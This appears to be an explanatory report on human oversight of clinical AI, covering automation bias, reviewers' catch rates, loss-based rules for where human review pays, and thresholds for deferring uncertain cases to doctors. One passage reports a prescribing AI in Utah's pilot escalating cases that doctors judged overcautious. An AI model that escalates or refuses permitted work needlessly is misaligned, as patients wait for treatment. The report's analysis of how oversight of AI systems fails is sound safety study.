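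In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. Based on the final records, clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42. They didn't act on it in the other 48, so the catch rate was about 42%, with a margin of error from 33% to 51%. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

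The 67 is difficult to interpret because the study had no comparison group. The team later audited the cases that reviewers had rated as major concerns and found that many were omissions, in which the AI had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then follows her original plan has failed to catch an error, but the AI did not introduce it. The ratings also depended partly on judgement, and one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

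Agweyu and colleagues also report that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages measure different things. A clinician had to change what she had written to benefit from good advice, but she counted as adopting a harmful endorsement of her own plan if she left the plan unchanged. A general reluctance to revise notes would produce a gap in this direction, even if clinicians did not prefer bad advice.

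*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a different chatbot, in which researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes who had received the chatbot's help and did hardly better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply copy its output. It is weaker evidence about how many errors physicians catch, because nobody had planted errors, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly proposed what the physicians would have written anyway.

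### Why reviewers miss errors

Missed errors have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One cause is anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. A doctor who opens a completed prescription for 10 mg of ramipril tends to ask whether 10 mg is acceptable, whereas with a blank page she would have to ask what dose the patient needs. Taib and colleagues saw something similar when they tracked the eyes of the mammography readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with the AI, against 0.47 without it. This small difference suggests that they searched those images a little less actively when they had the AI.

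Fluent writing may make reviewers more likely to accept an AI's errors. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that confident but incorrect arguments from a language model could anchor clinicians, especially trainees. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but notes that the studies it reviewed hadn't tested it directly.

Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. People who search for something they seldom find are more likely to miss it. In comments published by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, said that false negatives rise as a disease becomes less common. About 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer. Even if an AI removed half of the normal mammograms, only 0.8% of the remaining women would have it.

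AI errors at a medical practice may be just as rare. If an AI gets one renewal in 200 wrong and a doctor reviews 40 a day, she sees an average of one error per five-day week. Errors were far more common in the experiments, where 30% of the suggestions shown to the radiologists in 2023 were wrong, as was half of ChatGPT's altered set. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in routine work than in such experiments. For the same reason, reviewers can become less attentive as an AI becomes more accurate. If the AI's error rate halves and the doctor's attention drops as a result, the number of errors reaching patients falls by less than half.

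How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on the time allowed per case. A doctor with one minute for a renewal can't open old letters or look up an interaction, however alert she is. Ample time isn't always enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had it and still followed wrong advice. AI can also lengthen the work. AuntMinnie reports that the mammography readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. A hospital that expects AI to speed up reading may already have cut the time allowed for it.

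Sometimes the reviewer lacks the information needed to catch an error, as with the ramipril summary that left out the potassium result. The doctor could not have caught that error by reading the summary more closely.

Errors of this kind are common in medical AI. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed real hospital admissions to seven AI systems in stages, giving them only the information available at each point. The systems failed mostly by omitting urgent actions and settling on a diagnosis too early. Among replays of a Chinese hospital's cardiology admissions that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. A doctor who reviewed only the final diagnosis would have missed these decisions. Chen and colleagues add that omissions also account for most of the severe potential harm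 in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test built from real questions doctors had asked specialists.

The last cause is that reviewers who rely on AI for years may lose the skill needed to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors used to this software performed without it, in a paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that is summarised in Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

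The doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the decline may have other causes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution about blaming AI alone.

By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal on deskilling, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) calls the evidence on the question scarce. The colonoscopy study also measured what doctors found without AI, rather than how many AI errors they caught. But a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided would presumably find fewer of the ones the software misses.

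### When people and AI do better together

The outcome when doctors and AI work together depends on which is better at the task and which checks the other's work. These findings don't mean that either should work without the other.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content such as text or images. Because the experiments covered many fields and older AI systems, the findings are a reason to test a particular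 combination but don't predict how well it will do.

Early medical trials fitted this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning on written cases, although the model did well by itself. Later results have been somewhat better. A summary in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefits may be larger when doctors are trained in AI or use it in a structured way. But the problem persisted in the Pakistan trial, even though all of its physicians had 20 hours of training.

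Good average results can also hide automation bias. The Radiological Society of North America reported on 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and there was no evidence that their average sensitivity, specificity or reading time changed. This is compatible with the sharp drop that Taib and colleagues found, because an AI that is usually right can improve a radiologist's overall accuracy and still make her worse on the cases it gets wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its radiologists are on those cases as well as on average.

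Penda Health used AI to review clinicians' work, reversing the usual roles. Its newer system ran automatically while the clinician wrote notes, and issued a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful. The clinician still made every decision. If the AI misses a clinician's error, the patient is no worse off than without the AI, provided that the clinician hasn't become less careful because they expect an alert. The AI adds harm mainly when it leads the clinician to change a correct decision.

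*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The system prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits. These figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without AI, so the system had many errors to catch. A practice whose doctors make few mistakes could expect a smaller gain.

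Helping clinicians make fewer errors didn't clearly make their patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics in 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Officers with the AI wrote better notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and planned treatment better. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI, but chance could explain it, as the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit over two weeks is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

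In the trial, expert reviewers rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573, and ignored 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the alerts were sound, disregarding good advice was probably a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Having the AI check the doctor limits one kind of harm, but the doctor must still decide which alerts to follow.

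Such a system also needs some independence from the person it checks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested AI models on cases that came with a clinician's incorrect reasoning. The models' diagnoses got worse, and their recommendations repeated some of the clinician's harmful suggestions. An AI that reads "ramipril, stable, renew" before it looks at the blood tests may be swayed by that note, as a person would be. A practice could reduce this risk by having the AI assess the record before it sees the doctor's conclusion.

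### Designs meant to raise the catch rate

The most direct way to reduce anchoring is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A doctor who has already written "needs a potassium test first" will notice when the AI proposes an immediate renewal. This takes nearly as long as working without AI, so a practice would lose most of the time it hoped to save. It could instead use the method on a random sample of renewals, which would also show how the doctor performs unaided. Penda's first system used roughly this order. Clinicians wrote their notes before asking for advice, but they still didn't catch some harmful advice. This doesn't show whether the order helps, because no comparison group saw the advice first.

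A reviewer can also see the source data next to the AI's conclusion. For ramipril, the screen could show the latest potassium result, its date and a link to the original letter. It would also have to list the documents the AI left out, so that the reviewer could spot a letter it had ignored. The experiments on wrong advice didn't test this kind of display by itself.

Warning signals have stronger support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, then saw a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings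 from three language models. The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

For comparison, wrong advice had lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan by 14 points. The two trials used different models, so their results shouldn't be subtracted from each other, but the signals seem to recover a useful part of the loss. The trial of the signals can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference, and it used only written cases. The lights also add a risk, because if all three rating models share ChatGPT's mistake, a green light appears beside the wrong answer and the physician has even less reason to question it.

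*Inserted test errors* help make up for the rarity of real ones. In airport security, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. A medical practice could similarly add one wrong renewal a day to a doctor's queue of 40. After ten working weeks it would have 50 results, enough for a rough estimate of her catch rate, and she would have seen an error every day rather than once a week. The software must prevent any test renewal from reaching the pharmacy. The tests also need to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or the doctor will learn to spot the fakes. The clinical trials inserted errors only to measure reviewers, so they don't show whether regular tests would make doctors more careful.

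Capping how many cases a doctor may review in an hour or a day gives the doctor time to open each record and may reduce the fatigue that leads to automatic approval. But a doctor can spend three minutes on a prescription renewal and still accept the first answer. A cap also lengthens the queue unless the practice has more doctors, and some patients may then run out of tablets. None of these trials varied the number of cases, so each practice would need to measure the right limit for a given task.

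In a 2025 study, Google's guardrailed version of AMIE, a conversational medical AI, interviews patients but withholds individual medical advice. It then drafts a summary, a possible diagnosis and a plan, which a physician later reviews and edits before the patient receives anything. The physician doesn't have to be present for the interview, so she can review the case when she has time to concentrate. However, the AI alone decides which questions to ask, so its summary can have gaps that the physician doesn't notice.

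The evidence for this design comes only from simulated consultations, as Agweyu and colleagues note in comparing it with their own clinics. Scripted actors answer questions more predictably than sick people do. Comparing the quality of whole consultations also doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the physician catches, because a good result may mean the physician corrected many errors or the AI made few.

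A reviewer who spots an error still has to get it corrected. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 errors from their replayed cases. When the feedback only told the AI to reconsider a rejected decision, it resolved 24.8% of the errors. When the feedback stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason, it resolved 73.6%. But new potentially unsafe elements appeared within the next two stages after 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. If these simulation results hold in a real practice, a "reject" button that sends the renewal back to the AI will leave most errors in place. The doctor would do better to write the correct order herself, or to explain what is wrong and then review the whole revised prescription, including the parts that were right the first time.

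## A rule for deciding which steps need a human

A human reviewer may be worth having at one step of a prescription renewal but not at the next, even if at both steps she catches half of the AI's errors, introduces mistakes into a few of its correct outputs and takes a minute per case. The model below shows why by comparing the expected losses with and without her. Its numbers are invented, and a real practice would have to measure its own.

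### The comparison for one step

Suppose that the AI decides alone and is wrong on a share *p* of cases. People find a share *q* of those errors within the recovery window, and the model treats these as harmless. Each of the others causes a loss *L*. The average loss per case is

p(1 − q)L

A reviewer changes the number of errors that leave the step. She misses a share 1 − *c* of the AI's errors, and she turns a share *s* of its correct outputs into wrong ones. Every case also costs *R*, the price of the review and the delay it brings, whether or not anything was wrong. The average loss with review is

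(1 − q)L[p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s] + R

Review pays when it lowers the total, which happens when

(1 − q)L[pc − (1 − p)s] > R

The term in square brackets is the errors she removes minus the errors she adds. It is multiplied by the average harm of one error that leaves the step.

Loss and cost need a common unit. If one unit is a minute of a doctor's time, *L* = 1,000 means the practice would give up 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours, to prevent the harm from one uncorrected error. Someone has to choose *L*, and a patient might choose a different value from the practice manager. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a closely related rule for invoices and bank statements, also from theory alone.

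### A worked example and its break-even point

With *p* = 2%, *c* = 50%, *s* = 0.5%, *q* = 20% and *L* = 1,000, the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer removes 10 and adds 4.9, so 5.1 fewer errors leave the step. Each would have caused an average loss of 800 units, since people later catch one in five. Review therefore prevents a loss of about 4.1 units per case, and it is worthwhile if it takes less than about four minutes of a doctor's time, counting the delay.

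Suppose the practice buys a better AI, with *p* = 0.5%, and keeps the same reviewer. She removes 2.5 errors per 1,000 cases but still adds almost 5. Her review leaves patients worse off by about 2 units per case, even before counting her pay.

| | p = 2%, q = 20% | p = 0.5%, q = 20% | p = 2%, q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per case, AI alone | 16.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss per case with review, leaving out R | 11.9 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
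| Saved by review before its own cost | 4.1 | −2.0 | 0.3 |

The reviewer breaks even when she adds as many errors as she removes, which happens at an error rate of *s*/(*c* + *s*), or about 1% in her case. This rate doesn't depend on *L* or *q*. Below it, higher stakes make the reviewer's net effect worse, even though high stakes are the usual reason people ask for human review. A better remedy is to reduce *s*. If the practice required her to phone the patient before stopping a drug, and *s* fell to 0.1%, she would break even at an error rate of 0.2%.

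*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reaches a similar condition, that handing a set of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate on those cases than the model. The rule above reduces to this condition when the reviewer is equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs. But anchoring makes her worse at recognising wrong ones, so her unaided accuracy is a poor guide to *c*.

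When people find 95% of errors in time (the right-hand column of the table), the AI alone loses only 1 unit per case and review can save at most a quarter of a unit, far less than the cost of a minute of a doctor's time. If a review costs one unit, it is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 1.2% when *q* is 20%, and about 5% when *q* is 95%. Easily corrected steps therefore need less review. But the comparison should also include the cost of later detection, such as having a pharmacist phone every patient.

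### The six steps of a renewal

Applying the rule to the renewal gives roughly the allocation below. The assignments are qualitative, and a practice with frailer patients or worse records might change several of them.

| Step | Candidate for | Deciding term |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The AI alone | *p*: a patient who logs in has already identified the record, and can check the medicine and dose on the screen |
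| 2. Retrieval of records | Review after release, on a sample | *R*: seeing what a summary left out means opening the whole record, which takes too long for every case |
| 3. Screening questions | Review before release, unless the medicine is low-risk | *q*: a missed warning sign leaves an empty list that looks correct |
| 4. Decision to renew a moisturising cream | The AI alone | *L*: a wrong renewal does little harm |
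| 4. Decision to renew ramipril | Review before release, with the latest potassium result on the screen | *L* and *q*: the harm can be fatal and gives little warning |
| 4. Decision to refuse | Review before release | *L*: the patient may go without treatment |
| 4. Escalated case | A person | *p*: high or unknown |
| 5. Transmission | The AI alone | *p*: software can compare the order with the approved prescription exactly |
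| 6. Follow-up | Review after release | *q*: many tests can be a week late, so a weekly list of overdue patients reveals most omissions in time |

Judging each step by itself can mislead, because errors add up across steps. If four steps each go wrong in 0.5% of cases, about 2% of renewals end up wrong. Reviewing every step would then do harm, since each step's error rate is below the break-even rate, but a single review at the end could do more good than harm. The final reviewer needs to see the sources, or she will catch almost nothing that the summary left out.

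### Where the simple model goes wrong

The model assigns the same loss to every error, but renewing a drug the patient shouldn't have may do more or less harm than refusing one the patient needs. When a reviewer spoils a correct renewal, the result is usually a wrong refusal. Suppose a wrong refusal carries a loss of 100 and a wrong renewal a loss of 1,000. The reviewer who did harm at *p* = 0.5% now reduces the loss by an average of about 1.6 units per case, and her break-even rate drops from 1% to about 0.1%. For insulin, a wrong refusal may be the worse error. If its loss is five times that of a wrong renewal, the break-even rate is nearly 5%.

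A practice should therefore count hasty approvals and needless escalations separately. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal, the reviewing doctors wanted more information before agreeing to 9% of the AI's proposed renewals and thought 31% of its escalations were overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). These figures reflect doctors' opinions, not error rates. Still, a single agreement rate would have hidden that the AI could both propose renewals too readily and escalate too often in the same month.

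The catch rate may also fall as errors become rarer, just as radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when few patients have cancer. In an experiment from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people reviewed boxes that a mock AI had drawn around letters. The more accurate the AI became, the more often they accepted a box around the wrong letter. The effect may set in quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

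If *c* falls from 50% to 20% and *s* stays the same, the break-even rate rises from 1% to about 2.4%, and the review that saved 4.1 units in the example does net harm. Higher pay can restore some attention, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant climbs steeply as the AI improves. So *R* rises as the number of errors left to catch falls. A reviewer who has given up and approves everything has *c* = 0 and *s* = 0, so she does no damage, but the practice still pays *R* and gets no benefit from the review.

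Nobody knows *p* for a new group of patients. An AI tested on adults with high blood pressure may do much worse on pregnant women, and a clean record over a few cases proves little. Lonkar stresses that the upper bound on risk stays above zero even when testers have seen no errors. After 30 correct renewals in a row, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 correct renewals, all from the group in question and all checked by someone who can recognise an error. Doctors seem to share this concern. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,708 Chinese physicians, and 48% said a prescribing AI should be built on data from patients like their own. Until such data exist for a group, a person should decide its cases, whatever the AI's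 average error rate. Identifying these cases individually requires a threshold for single cases, which is a separate design problem.

### Thousands of errors from one model

An average loss per case also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Doctors tend to make different mistakes on different days, but if one model handles every renewal and misreads one laboratory's new report format, it will repeat the error for every patient whose results arrive in that format.

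Suppose a group of practices renews 10,000 prescriptions with *p* = 0.5%, so it expects 50 errors. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be between about 36 and 64. If the correlation between any two cases is just 0.01, the standard deviation grows from 7 to about 71. Most batches would then contain few errors, but an occasional batch would contain several hundred.

The expected number is 50 either way, so the formula gives the same result for both situations. But for the practices, 300 wrong prescriptions in one week take far longer to put right than six a week for a year, and some patients will run past their recovery window while they wait for a call. The one advantage of bunching is that somebody who finds one error can search for all the others, but this only helps if the error is noticeable. The faulty heart-risk calculator reached about 2,600 practices and went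 unrepaired for about seven years.

A second AI may make some of the same errors as the first, though engineers sometimes propose using one as the reviewer because it is cheap and doesn't get tired. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. The problem is worse with copies of a single model. In the simulated betting markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

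These studies compare different models or copies on the same question, so they don't measure how errors spread across patients, but they suggest that an AI reviewer's *c* will be lower than its accuracy implies. A practice would have to test the two AIs together, on cases the first one got wrong.

### Delay as part of the cost

*R* should include the harm to patients from waiting in the doctor's queue, as well as the doctor's salary for the minute of review. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients prefer healthcare providers' AI agents to public chatbots* reports a survey in which two in three respondents had at some time run out of medication while waiting for a refill to be approved. If 1% of patients run out before the doctor reaches their request, at a loss of 300 units each, the delay adds 3 units to *R* for a one-minute review, leaving almost nothing of the 4.1 units that review saved.

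The harm from delay also depends on how busy the reviewer is. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by adding a penalty to each minute of review for the extra waiting it causes everyone behind in the queue. In the simplest textbook queue, a doctor who can review 40 requests a day and receives 36 finishes each one, on average, a quarter of a day after it arrives. At 39 requests a day, the average is a full day. Adding review to one step can therefore hurt patients at a different step if the same doctor handles both. The harm also varies between patients, since someone with two weeks' tablets left loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow.

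### What intensive-care experts chose

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked AI developers and clinicians how much of the work in intensive care AI should do. They identified six core tasks by observing 30 morning shifts and reviewing hospital documents. Nineteen data scientists then took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The survey stopped after three rounds, when at least 70% agreed on a level of automation for every task. In separate interviews, 25 physicians and 36 nurses gave their views.

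| Task | Level the data scientists preferred | Agreement in the last round | Clinicians' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4: the AI works without human input | 72.7% | Yes, if it is reliable enough that they needn't watch it |
| Documenting clinical information | 3: the AI could work alone, but human input makes it more reliable | 90.1% | A great relief; they would check for errors |
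| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | They decide whether to follow the advice |
| Prescribing | 2: the AI helps, but people are always needed | 90.1% | They keep the final decision |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 90.1% | They keep the final decision |
| Interacting with patients | 1: the AI adds no significant help | 90.1% | People only |

Most of these choices fit the loss rule. Nobody can watch every vital sign around the clock, so for monitoring *R* is enormous and *c* is poor. One nurse said that supervising an AI monitor left her less time for the patient than before. For prescribing, the data scientists pointed to how serious mistakes are, which is *L*. One of them also argued that patients wouldn't die if automated monitoring sometimes failed, but that seems optimistic if the failure is a missed alarm in intensive care.

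If an AI is nearly perfect but clinicians can't understand or control it, Bienefeld and colleagues suggest considering full automation and moving legal responsibility away from the clinicians, because a person who can't judge the output adds little safety. Many hospitals would resist this. Bienefeld and colleagues would keep the AI out of the task if it is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians remain accountable.

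The study records preferences and forecasts, so it can't show that these levels are safe. The published percentages also fit 11 respondents better than 19, since two experts appear as 18.2%. The agreement on monitoring may therefore reflect the answers of eight people.

The study is also old for this field. It came out in July 2024 and treats prescribing as a single task, which later surveys divide up. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American prescribers whether they would support an AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% would support it for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. For new prescriptions and high-risk refills, support was 5% or less. Zhang and colleagues found a warmer reception in China, where 78% of respondents expected to be ready to use prescribing AI within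 five years and 55% named deciding whether to continue a current therapy as a good place to start. But 66% valued their own autonomy above the model's efficacy, so most still wanted to make the final decision. The two surveys asked different questions, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

Opinion is also changing on what counts as a single task. The physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* talked about handing over several consecutive activities at once. The view that AI should not interact with patients has become outdated fastest. Every data scientist in the 2024 study held it, but by 2026 a chatbot in Utah was asking patients about their medical history before renewing their prescriptions (AP, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

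### Decisions reserved to a person

That ban rested on the experts' view that one human being should care for another even if a machine could do the talking, and had little to do with error rates. Many people extend this view to decisions. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, even the most enthusiastic members of Australian discussion groups were uneasy about an AI replacing a health worker's decision. Of 20 professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 16 wanted an experienced clinician and an informed patient to oversee any decision that an AI recommends. Three arguments support extending the view to decisions.

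One concerns values. The formula requires *L* before anyone decides, but sometimes the decision is about what counts as a loss. An 84-year-old may prefer a clear head to a slightly lower risk of stroke. Until someone asks her, nobody knows which choice would be wrong, so there is no error rate to measure. This argument is strongest when a treatment starts, stops or changes its aim, especially near the end of life. It is weak for the tenth renewal of a tablet that she and her doctor chose together, unless something has changed. Utah's medical licensing board thinks something often has changed, and wrote in its letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, quoted by TechTarget, that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making".

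Consent is a different reason to require a human. A patient who agreed to be treated by a doctor didn't agree to be treated by software, which is a strong objection to replacing the doctor without telling anyone. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes, wanted to be able to opt in or out at any time. But consent doesn't require a human to decide in every case, because a patient who understands the arrangement can accept it, provided refusing doesn't mean a much longer wait.

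The last argument is that patients are owed an explanation. A clinician quoted in *Bridging perspectives* said, "If we cannot follow the logic, we cannot let it make the decision". This argument is strongest when the AI refuses a request. Someone who has been refused epilepsy tablets needs to know why, and needs to discuss the reason with a person who can change the outcome. Someone who got the tablets they asked for has less to complain about, although they may also want an explanation if the tablets later harm them.

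The reply is that people wrong patients too. A man who has a seizure because his prescription renewal waited four days in a queue can fairly complain that the practice put its principle before his health. Doctors also make mistakes, and patients never consented to those. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, about a quarter of physicians said that a good first use for prescribing AI would be in situations where relying on human decisions alone might critically delay treatment. This reply is strongest where a person has already made the value judgement, the decision repeats, and waiting does harm, and much weaker where the choice can wait a week. Human error by itself also doesn't show that the AI should decide alone, because the practice could have the AI check the doctor instead.

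If a practice thinks a person should make a decision, it has to pay for the time that person needs to weigh the patient's values and explain the result, because someone who approves by reflex does neither.

The two sides can partly compromise on routine renewals. A practice could let the AI renew low-risk medicines alone well before it lets the AI refuse anything alone. A doctor could then use some of the time saved to phone patients whose renewals are refused, explain the problem and arrange a few days' supply where that is safe.

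## Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

Suppose two patients ask for another two months of ramipril. One has taken the same dose for six years and had a normal potassium result last month. The other left hospital two weeks ago with three changes to her medicines. A doctor who reviews every ramipril renewal spends a minute on each. The practice could instead let the AI decide the renewals it is very likely to get right and send the rest to a doctor.

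### A threshold for each case

The loss formula for a whole step uses the AI's average error rate. For a single case *x*, the practice needs *p(x)*, the probability that the AI is wrong on that case, and *h(x)*, the probability that the doctor would be wrong if she decided it. The expected loss is p(x)(1 − q)L if the AI decides alone and h(x)(1 − q)L + R if the doctor does. Dividing both by (1 − q)L shows that the case should go to the doctor when

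p(x) > h(x) + R/((1 − q)L)

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the general rule for pattern-recognition machines that can either classify an item or reject it, leaving it to someone else at a known cost. If the cost of rejecting is a fraction of the cost of an error, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is smaller than that fraction. In the renewal, the fraction is the right-hand side of the formula above. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of rejecting differs from case to case.

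Suppose that *R* is 4 and that an error leaving the step causes an average loss of 800, as in the earlier example. For a doctor who never makes mistakes, *q* is 0 and *R*/((1 − *q*)*L*) is 4/800, so she should see every case on which the AI is more than 0.5% likely to be wrong. If she errs in 1% of cases, the threshold rises to 1.5%. Sending her a case with a 1.2% risk would cost 4 and prevent an average loss of only 1.6.

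The threshold also depends on the medicine. For a moisturising cream, an error might cause a loss of 8 units instead of 800. The doctor should then see only the requests that the AI is more likely than not to get wrong, and there would be almost none of these.

These thresholds assume that the doctor starts from a blank form. If she reviews the AI's draft instead, she will miss some of its errors, so *h(x)* rises with *p(x)*. If she catches 50% of the errors and has a miscorrection rate of 0.5%, a case is worth sending only when its risk is above about 2%. The practice benefits more from her time if she decides the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's answer.

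### What the practice gains by sorting

Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 renewals by its estimated chance of getting each one wrong. The estimates average 0.2% for the safest 500, 1% for the next 300, 4% for the next 150 and 20% for the last 50, for a total of 20 expected errors. The doctor gets 1% of renewals wrong, whichever ones she receives.

| Cases the AI decides alone | AI errors among them | Error rate among them | Loss per case over all 1,000 |
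|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 12.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 6.8 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 5.6 |
| 950 | 10 | 1.1% | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 16.0 |

The threshold of 1.5% gives the AI 800 cases and the doctor 200. The loss is 5.6 units per case, less than half of what it would be if either decided every case. The doctor's error rate on the hardest 50 will probably be higher than 1%, but even if she got a tenth of them wrong, she would still be a better choice than the AI, which gets a fifth of them wrong.

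The practice has to compare the threshold with the risk of the last cases it adds to the AI's share, not with the average error rate in the third column. If the AI decides 950 cases, its average error rate is 1.1%, below the 1.5% threshold, but 150 of those cases have a risk of 4% each and should have gone to the doctor. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a paper on quantum measurement, draws the same point from Chow's work, in which the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the threshold. It also notes that rejecting more cases brings diminishing returns. In the table, sending the riskiest 50 cases to the doctor removes ten of the AI's errors, while sending the 300 with a 1% risk removes three.

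### Whether the AI's probabilities can be trusted

This approach depends on the AI's estimate of its own risk of error. An estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is wrong, so that about ten of every 1,000 cases it rates at 1% risk are errors. If the AI in the example rated the 150 cases with an actual risk of 4% at only 1%, they would all pass the threshold and the loss would rise from 5.6 to 8.6 units per case.

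The risk scores have to separate safer cases from riskier ones as well as be calibrated. An AI that assigned a 2% risk to every renewal would be perfectly calibrated here, but its scores wouldn't help choose which ones the doctor should see.

Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) point out that they tend to be overconfident and that researchers haven't agreed on the best way to calculate a confidence score. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are significantly wrong and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the probabilities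 can't be known exactly in practice.

The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a machine for which declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making an error. The machine should answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right, so it should answer whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A practice can therefore concentrate its testing on cases near the threshold.

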